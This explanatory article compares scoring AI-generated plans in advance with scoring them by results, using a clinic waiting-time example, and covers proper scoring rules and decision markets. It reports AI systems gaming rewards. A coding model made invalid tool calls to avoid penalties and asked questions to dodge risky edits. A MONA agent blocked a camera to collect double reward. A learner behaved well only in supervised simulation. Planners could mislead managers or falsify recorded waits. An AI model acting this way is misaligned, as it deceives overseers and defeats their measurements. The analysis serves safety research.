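# Grading AI-Generated Plans by Results or by Advance Evaluation

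## Planners, evaluators and the two kinds of score

An AI model that writes plans for other people to carry out can learn from two kinds of score. Its developers can have someone read and score each plan before anybody acts on it, or they can wait until somebody has carried the plan out and compute the score from what happened. Scoring in advance rewards whatever looks good to the reader, including things the reader has misjudged. Scoring by results rewards plans that work, but results also depend on luck, on whether anyone used the plan, and on how closely they followed it. AI safety researchers care about this because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. If a model scores better when people follow its advice, it may learn to get people to follow its advice, whether or not the advice is good.

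The *planner* is the model that writes the plan. The *executor* is the person, team or system that carries it out, and the *evaluator* is the person or model that scores it beforehand.

### A plan for a clinic

Suppose patients at an outpatient clinic wait an average of 50 minutes between arriving and seeing a doctor. The manager asks a language model for ways to cut that time, and the model writes four plans. One spreads out appointments that the clinic now books in blocks on the hour, and puts a nurse at the door to order routine blood tests before patients see the doctor. The others add an evening session, send text reminders to reduce missed appointments, and move follow-up visits to the telephone. The manager picks the plan with the spread-out appointments, the staff carry it out, and three months later the clinic measures waiting times again.

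The language model is the planner and the staff are the executor. The evaluator could be an experienced clinic administrator whom the developers pay to read plans, or a second model. The manager decides what happens at the clinic, while the evaluator's score is used in training. One person could do both jobs, but the decision doesn't always match the score. If the budget has run out, for example, a manager may turn down a plan that the evaluator scored highly.

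### How a score changes behaviour

Developers commonly turn scores into changes of behaviour by *reinforcement learning*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and therefore to each possible plan. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities. The training program asks the planner for several plans in answer to the same request, obtains a score for each, and subtracts a *baseline*, a reference value such as the average score of the batch. It then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that plans above the baseline become a little more likely and plans below it a little less likely. In symbols, each plan contributes

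change in parameters ∝ (score − baseline) × ∇ log p(plan)

where p(plan) is the probability that the planner gave to that plan, and ∇ log p(plan) is the direction of change in the parameters that raises it fastest. If the four clinic plans score 8, 7, 5 and 4, the average is 6 and the differences are +2, +1, −1 and −2. The plan that scored 8 gets the strongest push upwards. Had a more generous evaluator added three points to every plan, the average would have risen by three as well and the update would have been the same.

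Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of the text, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). If a five-step answer goes wrong at the third step, the penalty applies to the whole answer, and only many examples can reveal which step was at fault.

An *episode* is the stretch of activity whose scores the training program uses in a single update to the behaviour within that stretch. If the planner writes one plan and gets one score, the episode is that plan. If the planner also answers the manager's questions and sends the staff revised instructions every week, and the developers use the final waiting times to reinforce all of those messages, the episode lasts three months. A persuasive reply to the manager in the first week can then earn credit for short waits in the twelfth week.

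The score goes to the training program and is not a payment to the model. Saying that a planner "gains" from something means that its expected score is higher.

### The same plan, scored twice

An *advance score* is a training score that someone sets before anyone carries out the plan. For example, the administrator might read the plan with the spread-out appointments and give it 8 out of 10 because she likes the nurse at the door but doubts that the receptionists will accept the new timetable. The developers can use the score for training the same afternoon.

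A *result score* is a training score that the developers compute from what they observe after the executor carries out the plan. Here it could be the drop in the average wait, in minutes. The invented figures below show the same plan in four possible histories.

| What happens to the plan | Advance score (out of 10) | Result score (minutes cut) |
|---|---|---|
| The manager picks it, the staff follow it, and the wait falls from 50 to 38 minutes | 8 | 12 |
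| The manager picks it, reception goes back to block booking in week five, and the wait falls to 47 | 8 | 3 |
| The manager picks it, the staff follow it, a flu outbreak fills the clinic, and the wait rises to 54 | 8 | −4 |
| The manager picks the evening session instead | 8 | none, unless the developers assign one |

The advance score is 8 in every row because the administrator gave it before any of this happened. This keeps the flu from lowering the planner's score, but it also leaves the administrator's mistakes uncorrected. If the clinic's nurses have no authority to order blood tests, and the administrator overlooked this, the plan keeps its 8 and training leads the planner to produce more plans like it, whereas waiting times would have exposed the error.

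An advance score can be a forecast of results. If an evaluator predicts that the plan will save ten minutes and enters ten as the score, that is still an advance score, because it stays at ten whatever the clinic measures later.

### Steps and final answers

Writers on AI often call scoring by results "outcome-based" and scoring in advance "process-based". In research on language models, the same terms usually distinguish grading only the final answer of a text from grading each step that leads to it. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), for example, outcome supervision rewards a correct final answer and process supervision rewards each correct step of reasoning. A program that checks the last line of a maths solution therefore provides outcome supervision, even though nobody has carried anything out.

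Much of the early evidence on this contrast comes from school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. For the most outcome-based method, they generated 96 solutions per problem, kept those with the right final number, trained the model to reproduce them, and repeated the cycle. For a process-based method, they trained a model to imitate complete solutions written by people. The two models had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% for the outcome-based model and 22.3% for the one trained on human solutions.

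Their reasoning differed more. Uesato and colleagues also measured trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. It was 19.8% for the outcome-based model and 11.4% for the imitator, though the annotators disagreed enough to make both figures rough. One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The outcome-based model reached the correct answer, 12, through the false step "there are 2 days in a day", which a check of only the final number would not detect.

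Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a larger advantage for grading steps. They used MATH, a much harder set of problems, and trained reward models, which score solutions. The process-supervised model was trained on about 800,000 marks from people who labelled each step of 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Each reward model then picked the best of many candidate solutions to each problem. The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and it beat the outcome-supervised model at every number of candidates they tried. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 candidates to choose from, the process-supervised model scored 72.9% and the outcome-supervised model scored 63.8%.

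Lightman and colleagues say their study differs from the earlier one mainly in its stronger base model, greater amount of human feedback and harder problems. They also kept the model that writes the solutions fixed throughout. Their experiment compares ways of training the model that grades solutions, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when a solution-writing model is trained on those grades.

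Neither study bears directly on the clinic, where outcomes take more work to grade than plans. Lightman and colleagues had the reverse situation. They could supervise outcomes without human labour because a computer can check the final answer to every MATH problem, but they needed people to mark the steps. At the clinic, an administrator can mark the plan in an afternoon, while measuring the outcome takes three months and requires a staff.

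Step-by-step against final-answer grading is one axis, and before against after effects in the world is another. All four combinations are possible.

| | One score for the whole | A score for each step |
|---|---|---|
| **Before any effects in the world** | A program checks the last line of a maths solution; the administrator gives the clinic plan 8 out of 10 | A marker checks every line of the solution; the administrator scores the timetable and the door nurse separately |
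| **After effects in the world** | The clinic reports the fall in the average wait after three months | The clinic introduces the measures one at a time and credits each with the change that follows it |

Scores for individual steps can still depend on results. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who evaluates an intermediate step may judge the step itself or defer to evaluations of what it led to. In their outcome-supervised reward model, every step of a solution carries the same label, which records whether the solution ended in the right answer. The problem is greater for systems that act. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a paper from August 2026, says in its review of earlier work that the correctness of an agent's single action, unlike that of a line of mathematics, is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. A developer who grades a planner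 "by process" in this way is still scoring each step by its results.

The two axes line up in some cases, which may be why people confuse them. Uesato and colleagues note that their terms apply to any sequence of actions, although the only actions in GSM8K are reasoning steps. They give the example of an assistant that deals with the same users repeatedly. If developers train it on total user satisfaction, it may nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. Grading each action here also means grading it before its later effects arrive. Uesato and colleagues expect the choice of grading method to matter more outside mathematics. Bad steps in mathematics usually spoil the answer, whereas manipulating a user can raise reported satisfaction.

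### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An action's consequences affect the choice only to the extent that the overseer would foresee them. Christiano accepted that an approval-directed chess player would make the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if other moves are better.

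In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) approaches planning from engineering. He argues that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals, and could consist of many services that each perform a bounded task. Planning is one of these services, and his worked example is a system that designs things for people to build. The system discusses with its users what they want, turns that into a technical specification, and then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. Designs that survive screening and comparison with their competitors may be used. Drexler expects people to keep making the decisions about high-level strategy, because a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. The system need not give these options a single ranking, since it can describe the mix of costs, benefits and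 risks of each one.

The clinic manager with four plans is a small example of this arrangement. Drexler's scoring happens mostly in advance, during the design process, but he also allows for results. Experience with designs in use informs later designs, and developers use it to upgrade the system's components.

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought placed AI systems on a spectrum from "supervising outcomes" to "supervising process", which has given the debate much of its vocabulary. Their example of a business adviser resembles the clinic. At the outcome end, developers train a network on trades, product launches and hiring decisions, each scored by business returns, so that it learns actions that look good in hindsight. At the process end, the system imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to evaluate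 them thoroughly. In between, people choose the actions in advance, but when several look about equally good, an opaque predictor of long-term metrics picks among them. Ought also puts Drexler's services in the middle, because each has a clearly defined role but developers optimise it individually for outcomes.

Ought preferred the process end of the spectrum for two reasons. For tasks such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, outcome data are expensive or even impossible to gather, and where outcome measures exist, a capable system may learn to game them. But the spectrum defines "outcome" broadly. The term covers business returns years later as well as ratings of a question-answering system's final answers, which the system uses to learn its search queries, even though people observe only text in that case.

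The term "process" is also used inconsistently. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* reports that it took many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to find out what Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, meant by the phrase. On this account, Ought's version relies on limiting how much opaque computation happens between steps that people can check. Karnofsky's version allows any amount and requires only that no training signal pass through real actions and their consequences. A model could think unobserved for five hours, then propose an email, and still count as process-supervised in Karnofsky's sense if it had no internet access or human contact during those hours. His sense is the closest to advance scoring, and it is now also known by the name of a training method, *MONA* (2025), which adds an overseer's approval to the immediate reward.

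Other prominent researchers want AI systems to learn more from results. "Welcome to the Era of Experience", by Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, and David Silver, discusses moving beyond learning from human data alone, to systems that learn autonomously from their own interactions and observations. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) introduces a talk in which Sutton presented the paper. A planner that learned from the clinic's waiting times would be one such system.

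### Adoption and execution

Once the clinic's waiting times enter the score, it matters whether the planner gains from having its plan adopted. This depends on the last row of the first table. Suppose the developers score a plan by the minutes it saves if somebody carries it out, and give it zero if nobody does. Then a sentence that makes the manager more likely to choose a plan that will save some time raises that plan's expected score, whether or not the sentence is true. Drexler wrote that an advisory system that optimises its advice to produce results can be expected to distort its assessments of costs, benefits and risks so that fallible clients go along with it. He thought developers could avoid this by optimising for results conditional on the client accepting the advice.

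It also matters whether the planner gains from *how* the staff carry out the plan. In the invented figures, the wait falls to 38 minutes if reception keeps to the new timetable and to 47 if it drifts back, a difference of nine minutes. A planner could gain those minutes by writing clear instructions and a rota that people can keep, which is what the manager would want. If it can send messages during the three months, it could also press the staff to skip their breaks, or tell reception to check patients in late so that the wait is measured from a later time. Each of these would reduce the measured wait and raise the result score.

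A planner's *stake in execution* is how much its expected score changes depending on whether, or how, someone carries out its plan. An advance score is final before the manager chooses, so for that plan the stake is zero.

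## When scoring by results rewards getting a plan carried out

When developers score plans by their results, how much the planner gains from getting a plan carried out depends partly on how they treat plans that nobody carries out. Those plans have no results to score. The developers can give them a fixed score, leave them out of training, or adjust the scores of the plans that did go ahead. The derivation below, which does not come from a published source, applies the update rule above to plans that may or may not go ahead.

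### Giving unused plans a fixed score

Let e be a plan's *adoption probability*, the chance that someone chooses the plan and carries it out, and let Q be its mean result score when that happens. Suppose every unused plan gets the same score, c. Then

expected score = eQ + (1 − e)c = c + e(Q − c)

If the planner can make adoption more likely without changing anything else, its expected score changes in proportion to Q − c, which is its stake in adoption. The stake is positive if the plan would do better than c and negative if it would do worse, in which case the planner gains if the manager rejects it.

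Suppose two clinic plans are scored by results from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (the waiting-time target met in full). Plan A has a Q of 0.9, but it is dry and demanding for the receptionists, and the manager would adopt it only 30% of the time. Plan B has a Q of 0.6, but it opens with a glowing account of another clinic's success, and the manager would adopt it 80% of the time. If unused plans score 0, the expected scores are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for A and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for B, so training favours B.

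Given this manager, B also does the clinic more good on average, so the score isn't simply wrong. But the planner could raise plan A's expected score more by misleading the manager than by making the plan better. Improving the plan from 0.9 to 1 would add 0.03, while a false sentence that raised its chance of adoption from 30% to 80% would add 0.45.

A higher c changes the order. The two plans tie at c = 0.42, and at c = 0.5 plan A leads by 0.62 to 0.58. But no single value of c removes the stake for both plans, because they have different values of Q and Q − c can be zero for only one of them.

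An experiment in automated AI research used c = 0. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose ideas for improving the code that trains other models. A second language model turned each idea into code and ran it. In one of their two settings, the score was 1 divided by the final loss (the prediction error) of a small language model trained for 25 minutes, and an idea whose code failed scored 0. The unmodified code had a loss of 3.255, which would score 0.307. The best loss they found, in a separate search with stronger models, was 3.141, which would score 0.318. That improvement would add about 0.011 to the score, while getting code to run with no improvement would add 0.307, more than 25 times as much.

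Training moved the planner towards ideas the executor could carry out. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 after 68 rounds. The average score rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend. Ideas with longer reasoning failed more often, and the planner's reasoning grew shorter during training. Si and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning went with more complex ideas, which the executor was less able to implement.

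The experiment shows a planner drifting towards plans with a high e while its best plans get no better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the zero score. Reinforcement learning often narrows the range of a model's outputs, and Si and colleagues also mention the base model's lack of diversity and the absence of any reward for exploring. The experiment also doesn't test persuasion, because the executor attempted every idea.

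Some products score output only by whether users adopt it. Cursor, a code editor company, trained its Tab model to suggest code as a programmer types. It used policy gradient methods, which include the update rule above. In a simplified example summarised in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one −0.25. The expected score of a suggestion is then 0.75e − 0.25(1 − e), or e − 0.25, which doesn't include Q. This may do little harm when a programmer can check a few lines at a glance, but the clinic manager has to decide three months before the results come in.

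### Leaving unused plans out of training

The developers could instead train only on plans that went ahead. A plan then contributes to the update only when someone adopts it, so its average contribution is

average change in parameters ∝ e(Q − b) × ∇ log p(plan)

where b is the baseline. This has the same effect as giving unused plans a score of exactly b. The training program now subtracts the baseline only from the scores of adopted plans, so a persuasive plan incurs the subtraction more often, and the size of b matters.

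| Baseline b | Plan A: 0.3 × (0.9 − b) | Plan B: 0.8 × (0.6 − b) | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.24 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.08 | A |
| 0.682 | 0.07 | −0.07 | A |

The last row shows the case where the planner writes the two plans equally often and the baseline is the mean result of the adopted ones, which is (0.27 + 0.48) / (0.3 + 0.8) = 0.682. Plan B is now below the baseline, so the update makes it less likely each time the manager adopts it. Nothing happens when the manager turns it down, so the planner gains when its weak plans are turned down.

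If the model wrote plan B so badly that the manager adopted it only 20% of the time, the average push against B would shrink from 0.07 to 0.02 at the same baseline. The mean result of adopted plans would rise from 0.68 to 0.78, although neither plan would work any better. Training with this baseline raises that mean, which the model can do by getting poor plans rejected as well as by writing good ones.

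Something close to this happened with Composer, a coding model from the company behind Tab. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company trained Composer on its interactions with real users. Composer works partly through tool calls, which are commands in a set format for actions such as reading a file or running a program. At first the developers discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative score for them. The developers fixed this by keeping those examples in training as negative ones, which in the notation here means giving them a low c instead of dropping them.

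Jackson and colleagues also describe a less obvious version. Part of Composer's score came from the edits it made to users' code, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it hadn't written could not lower its score. Without a correction, its editing rate would have fallen steeply. A planner trained on adopted plans could likewise learn to answer hard requests with questions or with plans too vague to use. The account comes from the company itself and gives no figures for how often either behaviour occurred.

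A small change in the code can reverse the result. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains a model to do research with search tools, excludes runs from the update if they hit a length or turn limit before producing an answer, but still counts their rewards in the group average. If the clinic's developers did the same and gave each unused plan a reward of 0, the baseline would fall to (0.27 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.375. Plan A's average push would be 0.16 and plan B's 0.18, so B would be ahead again.

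Rewarding a higher e can also be right. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that solves mathematics problems under a length limit, which at first cut off about 40% of its responses. Cut-off responses scored 0, so accuracy could improve if the model finished more often or if it was right more often when it finished. The second improvement began only after about 100 training steps. When the developers left the cut-off responses out of the update, accuracy among finished responses kept rising. Yet they found that penalising the cut-off responses made the model use less text and did not limit its improvement in later stages of training. The penalty rewarded finishing within the limit, which the developers wanted, but a clinic doesn't want its planner to get the manager's approval by whatever means it can.

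### Dividing by the adoption probability

A third option is to give unused plans 0 and divide each result by the plan's adoption probability. The expected score is then

e × (Q / e) + (1 − e) × 0 = Q

Plan A scores 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 when the manager adopts it, which happens 30% of the time, so its average score is 0.9. Plan B scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 when adopted, which happens 80% of the time, so its average is 0.6. Training now favours A, and making a plan more persuasive doesn't raise its average score. If a more glowing introduction raised B's adoption probability to 95%, its score when adopted would fall to 0.6 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63 and its average would stay at 0.6.

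The zeros for unused plans have to stay in training. If the developers divide by e but drop those plans, the average push becomes Q − eb, and a positive baseline b rewards the planner for making its plans less likely to be carried out.

The correction also needs the true adoption probability, e. If the developers assume 50% for both plans, A averages 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.54 and B averages 0.96. Any persuasive technique that raises the real adoption probability without raising the developers' estimate increases a plan's average score in the same proportion. The developers' estimate will be rough when a human manager chooses the plan, but the odds are known exactly when a lottery chooses between shortlisted plans.

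A plan with an e of zero never produces a result to divide by e. When e is very small, high scores are rare but huge. If e is 1%, a result of 0.9 becomes a score of 90 about once in a hundred attempts. Estimators for logged data use the same division. Theorems on paying experts whose forecasts guide a decision address a related problem, which *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) treats as one case of a general result.

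### How people carry out the plan and measure it

Dividing by e removes the planner's stake in whether its plan goes ahead, but the planner still has a stake in how the plan is carried out, because Q depends on what happens after adoption.

In the invented clinic figures, the cut is 12 minutes if reception keeps to the new timetable and 3 if it doesn't. If the chance of keeping to it is 70%, Q is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 = 9.3 minutes. At 90%, Q is 11.1, a gain of 1.8 minutes. If unused plans score 0 and the score isn't divided by e, this gain counts only when the plan is adopted, so at an adoption probability of 30% it adds 0.54 to the expected score. Dividing by e raises that to the full 1.8. The correction for adoption therefore strengthens the planner's incentive to influence execution.

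Rewarding plans that get carried out is often welcome, because the executor can make a large difference. In one of Si and colleagues' settings, 84% of the ideas written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet ran successfully when the same model implemented them, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. A planner trained with a weak executor may learn to avoid good plans that only a stronger executor could carry out.

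A planner that only hands over a document has less opportunity to influence execution than one that can send messages throughout the three months. The first planner could still give itself a role in carrying out the plan, for instance by telling the staff to consult it every week.

A plan can also shorten the recorded wait without shortening the actual one. Suppose that under plan C, reception registers patients only when a nurse is free to see them. Patients still wait 50 minutes, but the recorded wait falls to 35. Plan C scores 15 minutes, more than the new timetable achieves when everyone follows it. If its adoption probability is 50%, dividing by e gives it 30 minutes half the time, which again averages 15. The division doesn't remove the false improvement because it is part of Q. To detect it, the clinic would need a separate measurement, such as asking patients when they arrived.

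*MONA* includes a toy version of the same problem. An agent on a grid has to push a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could push both into the hole and collect the reward twice.

Plan C's flaw is easier to spot in advance than from the results. An administrator who reads the plan can see that it won't shorten anyone's wait, and can give it a low score. But if the developers ask her to predict the *recorded* wait, an accurate forecast will earn plan C a high score.

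### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts. If investors believe a prediction that a company will do well, they may put money into it, which helps make the prediction true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to train a forecaster that gains nothing from such effects. They use "oracle" to mean an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a score only when nobody reads its answer.

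It works as follows. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit. With a small probability, an erasure event E hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true value of F and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets 0, its episode ends, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. The reward is

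R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happened and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the value it actually expects. One example is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign.

The best answer is then the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't raise its score by influencing readers, because it is scored only when nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy and the reward comes from the other, so the answer's influence on readers doesn't affect the reward.

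Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if the prediction was erased. If people saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company with a fixed profit of 6 and a prediction of 6 would earn 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the others, because it had learned to predict what would happen if no one saw the prediction. This makes its forecasts less accurate for anyone who acts on them.

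Sometimes that is the answer people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle plans with. It notes that a prediction of a future risk should turn out wrong, because people who hear it can prevent the harm.

This design doesn't work for plans. A company has a profit whether or not anyone reads a forecast of it, but a plan for the clinic has no result unless someone carries it out. If an erasure hid the plan from everyone, the wait would stay at about 50 minutes whatever the plan contained. Every plan would earn the same score, so training couldn't favor better plans. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a borderline case in which an oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work. Its answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment during an erasure. People can do that without reading the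 answer because they already know about the treatment, but they can't follow a plan they haven't read.

As a compromise, the developers could send a random selection of plans to a separate team and score only those. The manager's choices about the rest would then not affect the planner's score. But the separate team would have to read the plans it carried out, so its effort and the way it recorded the waits would still affect the score.

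### What the planner must be able to influence

A planner's stake in having its plan carried out affects training only if its output can change whether or how the plan is carried out. If the manager picks one of four plans at random, each has a 25% chance of being adopted, whatever its content. If unused plans score 0, a plan of quality Q has an expected score of Q / 4, so expected scores still rank the plans by quality. Training also can't reinforce persuasiveness if the planner never writes a more persuasive version of a plan.

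Limiting what the planner can say also limits its influence. A second design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a fixed list of answers, so it cannot add a glowing introduction. Its choice may still affect the outcome, as when naming a stock leads investors to bid up the price. For questions such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then scoring the oracle by how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

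The method of training matters too. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies learners whose actions a supervisor may override, much as the manager may turn down a plan. A learner has an incentive to respond to overrides only if they affect its reward by two routes, one through the behaviour it learns and one that bypasses that behaviour. At the clinic, the manager's preferences affect what the planner learns to write and also directly determine whether a plan goes ahead. Both routes can affect the planner's score when plans are scored by results, but the direct route is missing when they are scored in advance.

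In one of their experiments, an agent could work on a task in a simulation or in reality. Cheating scored 1 point instead of 0 in the simulation and 3 instead of 2 in reality. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked what it would do in the simulation, and if it would cheat there, aborted the real task with a penalty of 3 points. One learner used evolution strategies, which adjust behaviour according to the total reward alone, and learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality. Another used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the times when that action was carried out. It kept trying to cheat in both places, and the supervisor kept stopping it. Both results held in all 100 training runs.

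Q-learning ignored the supervisor because it estimated something like Q, the value of an action when it goes ahead, instead of eQ. The usual way of training language models is closer to the other method, because it credits the whole plan with a single final score, including any part earned by persuading the manager. Training can therefore strengthen persuasion even if the planner never comes to want its plans adopted.

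### What an advance score removes and what it leaves

Whichever score the developers use, something the planner writes can still raise it.

| What the planner's text might change | Result score, with 0 for unused plans | Result score divided by e | Advance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager adopts the plan | Changes the score | No effect on average, if e is known | No effect |
| How hard the staff work at it | Changes the score | Changes the score | No effect |
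| How the clinic records waiting times | Changes the score | Changes the score | No effect |
| What the evaluator thinks of the plan | No evaluator | No evaluator | Changes the score |

The last row shows the stake that remains. *MONA* proves a similar result for agents trained on an overseer's approval. Such an agent has no incentive to control later events or rewards, but it has an incentive to control the approval, for example by making a human rater believe an action will turn out well.

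This can show up in training even when nobody carries out a plan. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a language model to write research plans. The evaluator was a frozen copy of the same model, which checked each plan against a list of requirements taken from a published paper and against seven general guidelines. In early experiments the plans became much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each requirement, and language models used as graders tend to favour long answers. Goel and colleagues then strictly limited the length of the final plan but let the model reason at any length beforehand. Machine learning experts who compared the plans preferred the trained model's for 70% of the research goals, so the training had taught the model more than how to pad its plans. But the experts also judged the plans without carrying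 them out, so a flaw that both they and the evaluator tended to miss would not have counted against the trained model.

Pleasing an evaluator can also help a plan get adopted. If the clinic administrator gives higher scores to plans that open with a success story, the planner will learn to write such openings, and the manager may like them too. The planner's plans then become more persuasive even though it has no stake in the manager's choice.

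## Paying human advisers and forecasters by results or by judged work

The clinic's manager can also hire a consultant to write the plan. She can pay him for a report that an experienced reader considers sound, or make his pay depend on the waiting times. Economists and computer scientists have worked out what advice different payments encourage. They mostly assume that the adviser cares only about maximising his expected pay. Few consultants are like that, but the assumption suits a model in training, because reinforcement learning pushes its behaviour towards higher expected scores.

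### Paying for an accurate forecast

A *scoring rule* sets a forecaster's payment based on the forecast and the event that follows. As with the rule that scored the counterfactual oracle, a scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat payment of $5 is proper, but such a payment gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

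The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. In its simplest form, the forecaster pays a penalty of (r − x)², where r is the probability he reported and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the consultant believes a plan has a 70% chance of meeting the clinic's waiting-time target. If he reports 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 if the clinic meets the target and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21. Reporting 0.9 would raise the average to 0.25, and so would reporting 0.5. For a forecaster who believes the probability is q,

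expected penalty = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

An honest report makes the first term zero. The second term depends on how unpredictable the event is, and ranges from zero for a certainty to a maximum of 0.25 at even odds. A weather forecaster cannot change this term.

### When the forecast decides which plan goes ahead

A consultant can lower the second term if the manager uses his forecasts to choose a plan. Suppose he believes that spreading out the appointments has a 60% chance of meeting the target and the evening session has a 10% chance. If he reports this, the manager spreads out the appointments and his expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If he claims that spreading out the appointments has only a 5% chance, she picks the evening session. His expected penalty then falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and nobody discovers the lie because the other plan is never tried.

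*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an extreme case. The best action could lead to any of several outcomes with equal probability, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score that rewards accuracy, the expert expects a score of 1 for recommending the bad action, but only 1/4 for recommending the best action if it has four possible outcomes.

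The problem also affects markets. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders forecast the results of each available action by betting. The decision maker takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

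The market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. If the last trader is honest, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change the wind forecast. If she claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 because she improved the solar forecast. By her estimates, the lie reduces the company's chance of a profit from 40% to 33%.

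A false forecast can also persist. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A trader believes that two actions would succeed with probabilities of 80% and 75%, but the market's forecasts are 80% and 30%. She profits by moving the second forecast to 81%, which causes the second action to be chosen. A later trader with the same beliefs gains nothing by correcting the forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper when a fixed rule turns the forecasts into a single choice.

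A trader's temptation to misreport depends on her having influence over the market's final forecasts. Chen and Kash note that an ordinary proper scoring rule is enough to keep her honest if she is sure the market will end up with the right forecasts whatever she reports.

### Leaving the choice partly to chance

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues solve the problem by having the decision maker choose at random, giving every action some chance. She then divides the score by the probability of the action she takes. This is the same correction as dividing a result score by the plan's adoption probability, except that the decision maker sets the probabilities and so knows them exactly.

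Suppose the clinic manager picks the plan with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. After the division, each of the consultant's forecasts counts fully on average, however likely she is to pick that plan. Honest forecasts give him an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Claiming that the appointments have a 5% chance would raise the expected penalty to about 0.63.

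Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will concentrate on the questions the assistant is most likely to grade, unless the assistant weights the marks in the same way.

To keep the consultant honest, the clinic runs the evening session 5% of the time, although it expects the session to fail. This lowers its overall chance of meeting the target from 60% to 57.5%. It could reduce the 5% to 1%, but the largest possible penalty would then rise from 20 to 100. Chen and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. A strictly proper decision market must give every action some chance of being chosen, and the decision maker's worst-case loss has no limit if that chance can be arbitrarily close to zero. The consultant must also trust the manager to hold the lottery, because a manager who has heard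 the forecasts has an incentive to skip it and pick the plan with the better forecast.

Choosing randomly between actions doesn't help if the scores aren't weighted correctly. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, the decision maker picks between two actions with probabilities proportional to their forecast chances of success. The market forecasts are 80% and 70%, and a trader who agrees with both does best by changing them to 75% each. The decision maker then can't tell from the forecasts which action is more likely to succeed.

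### Paying the adviser in shares

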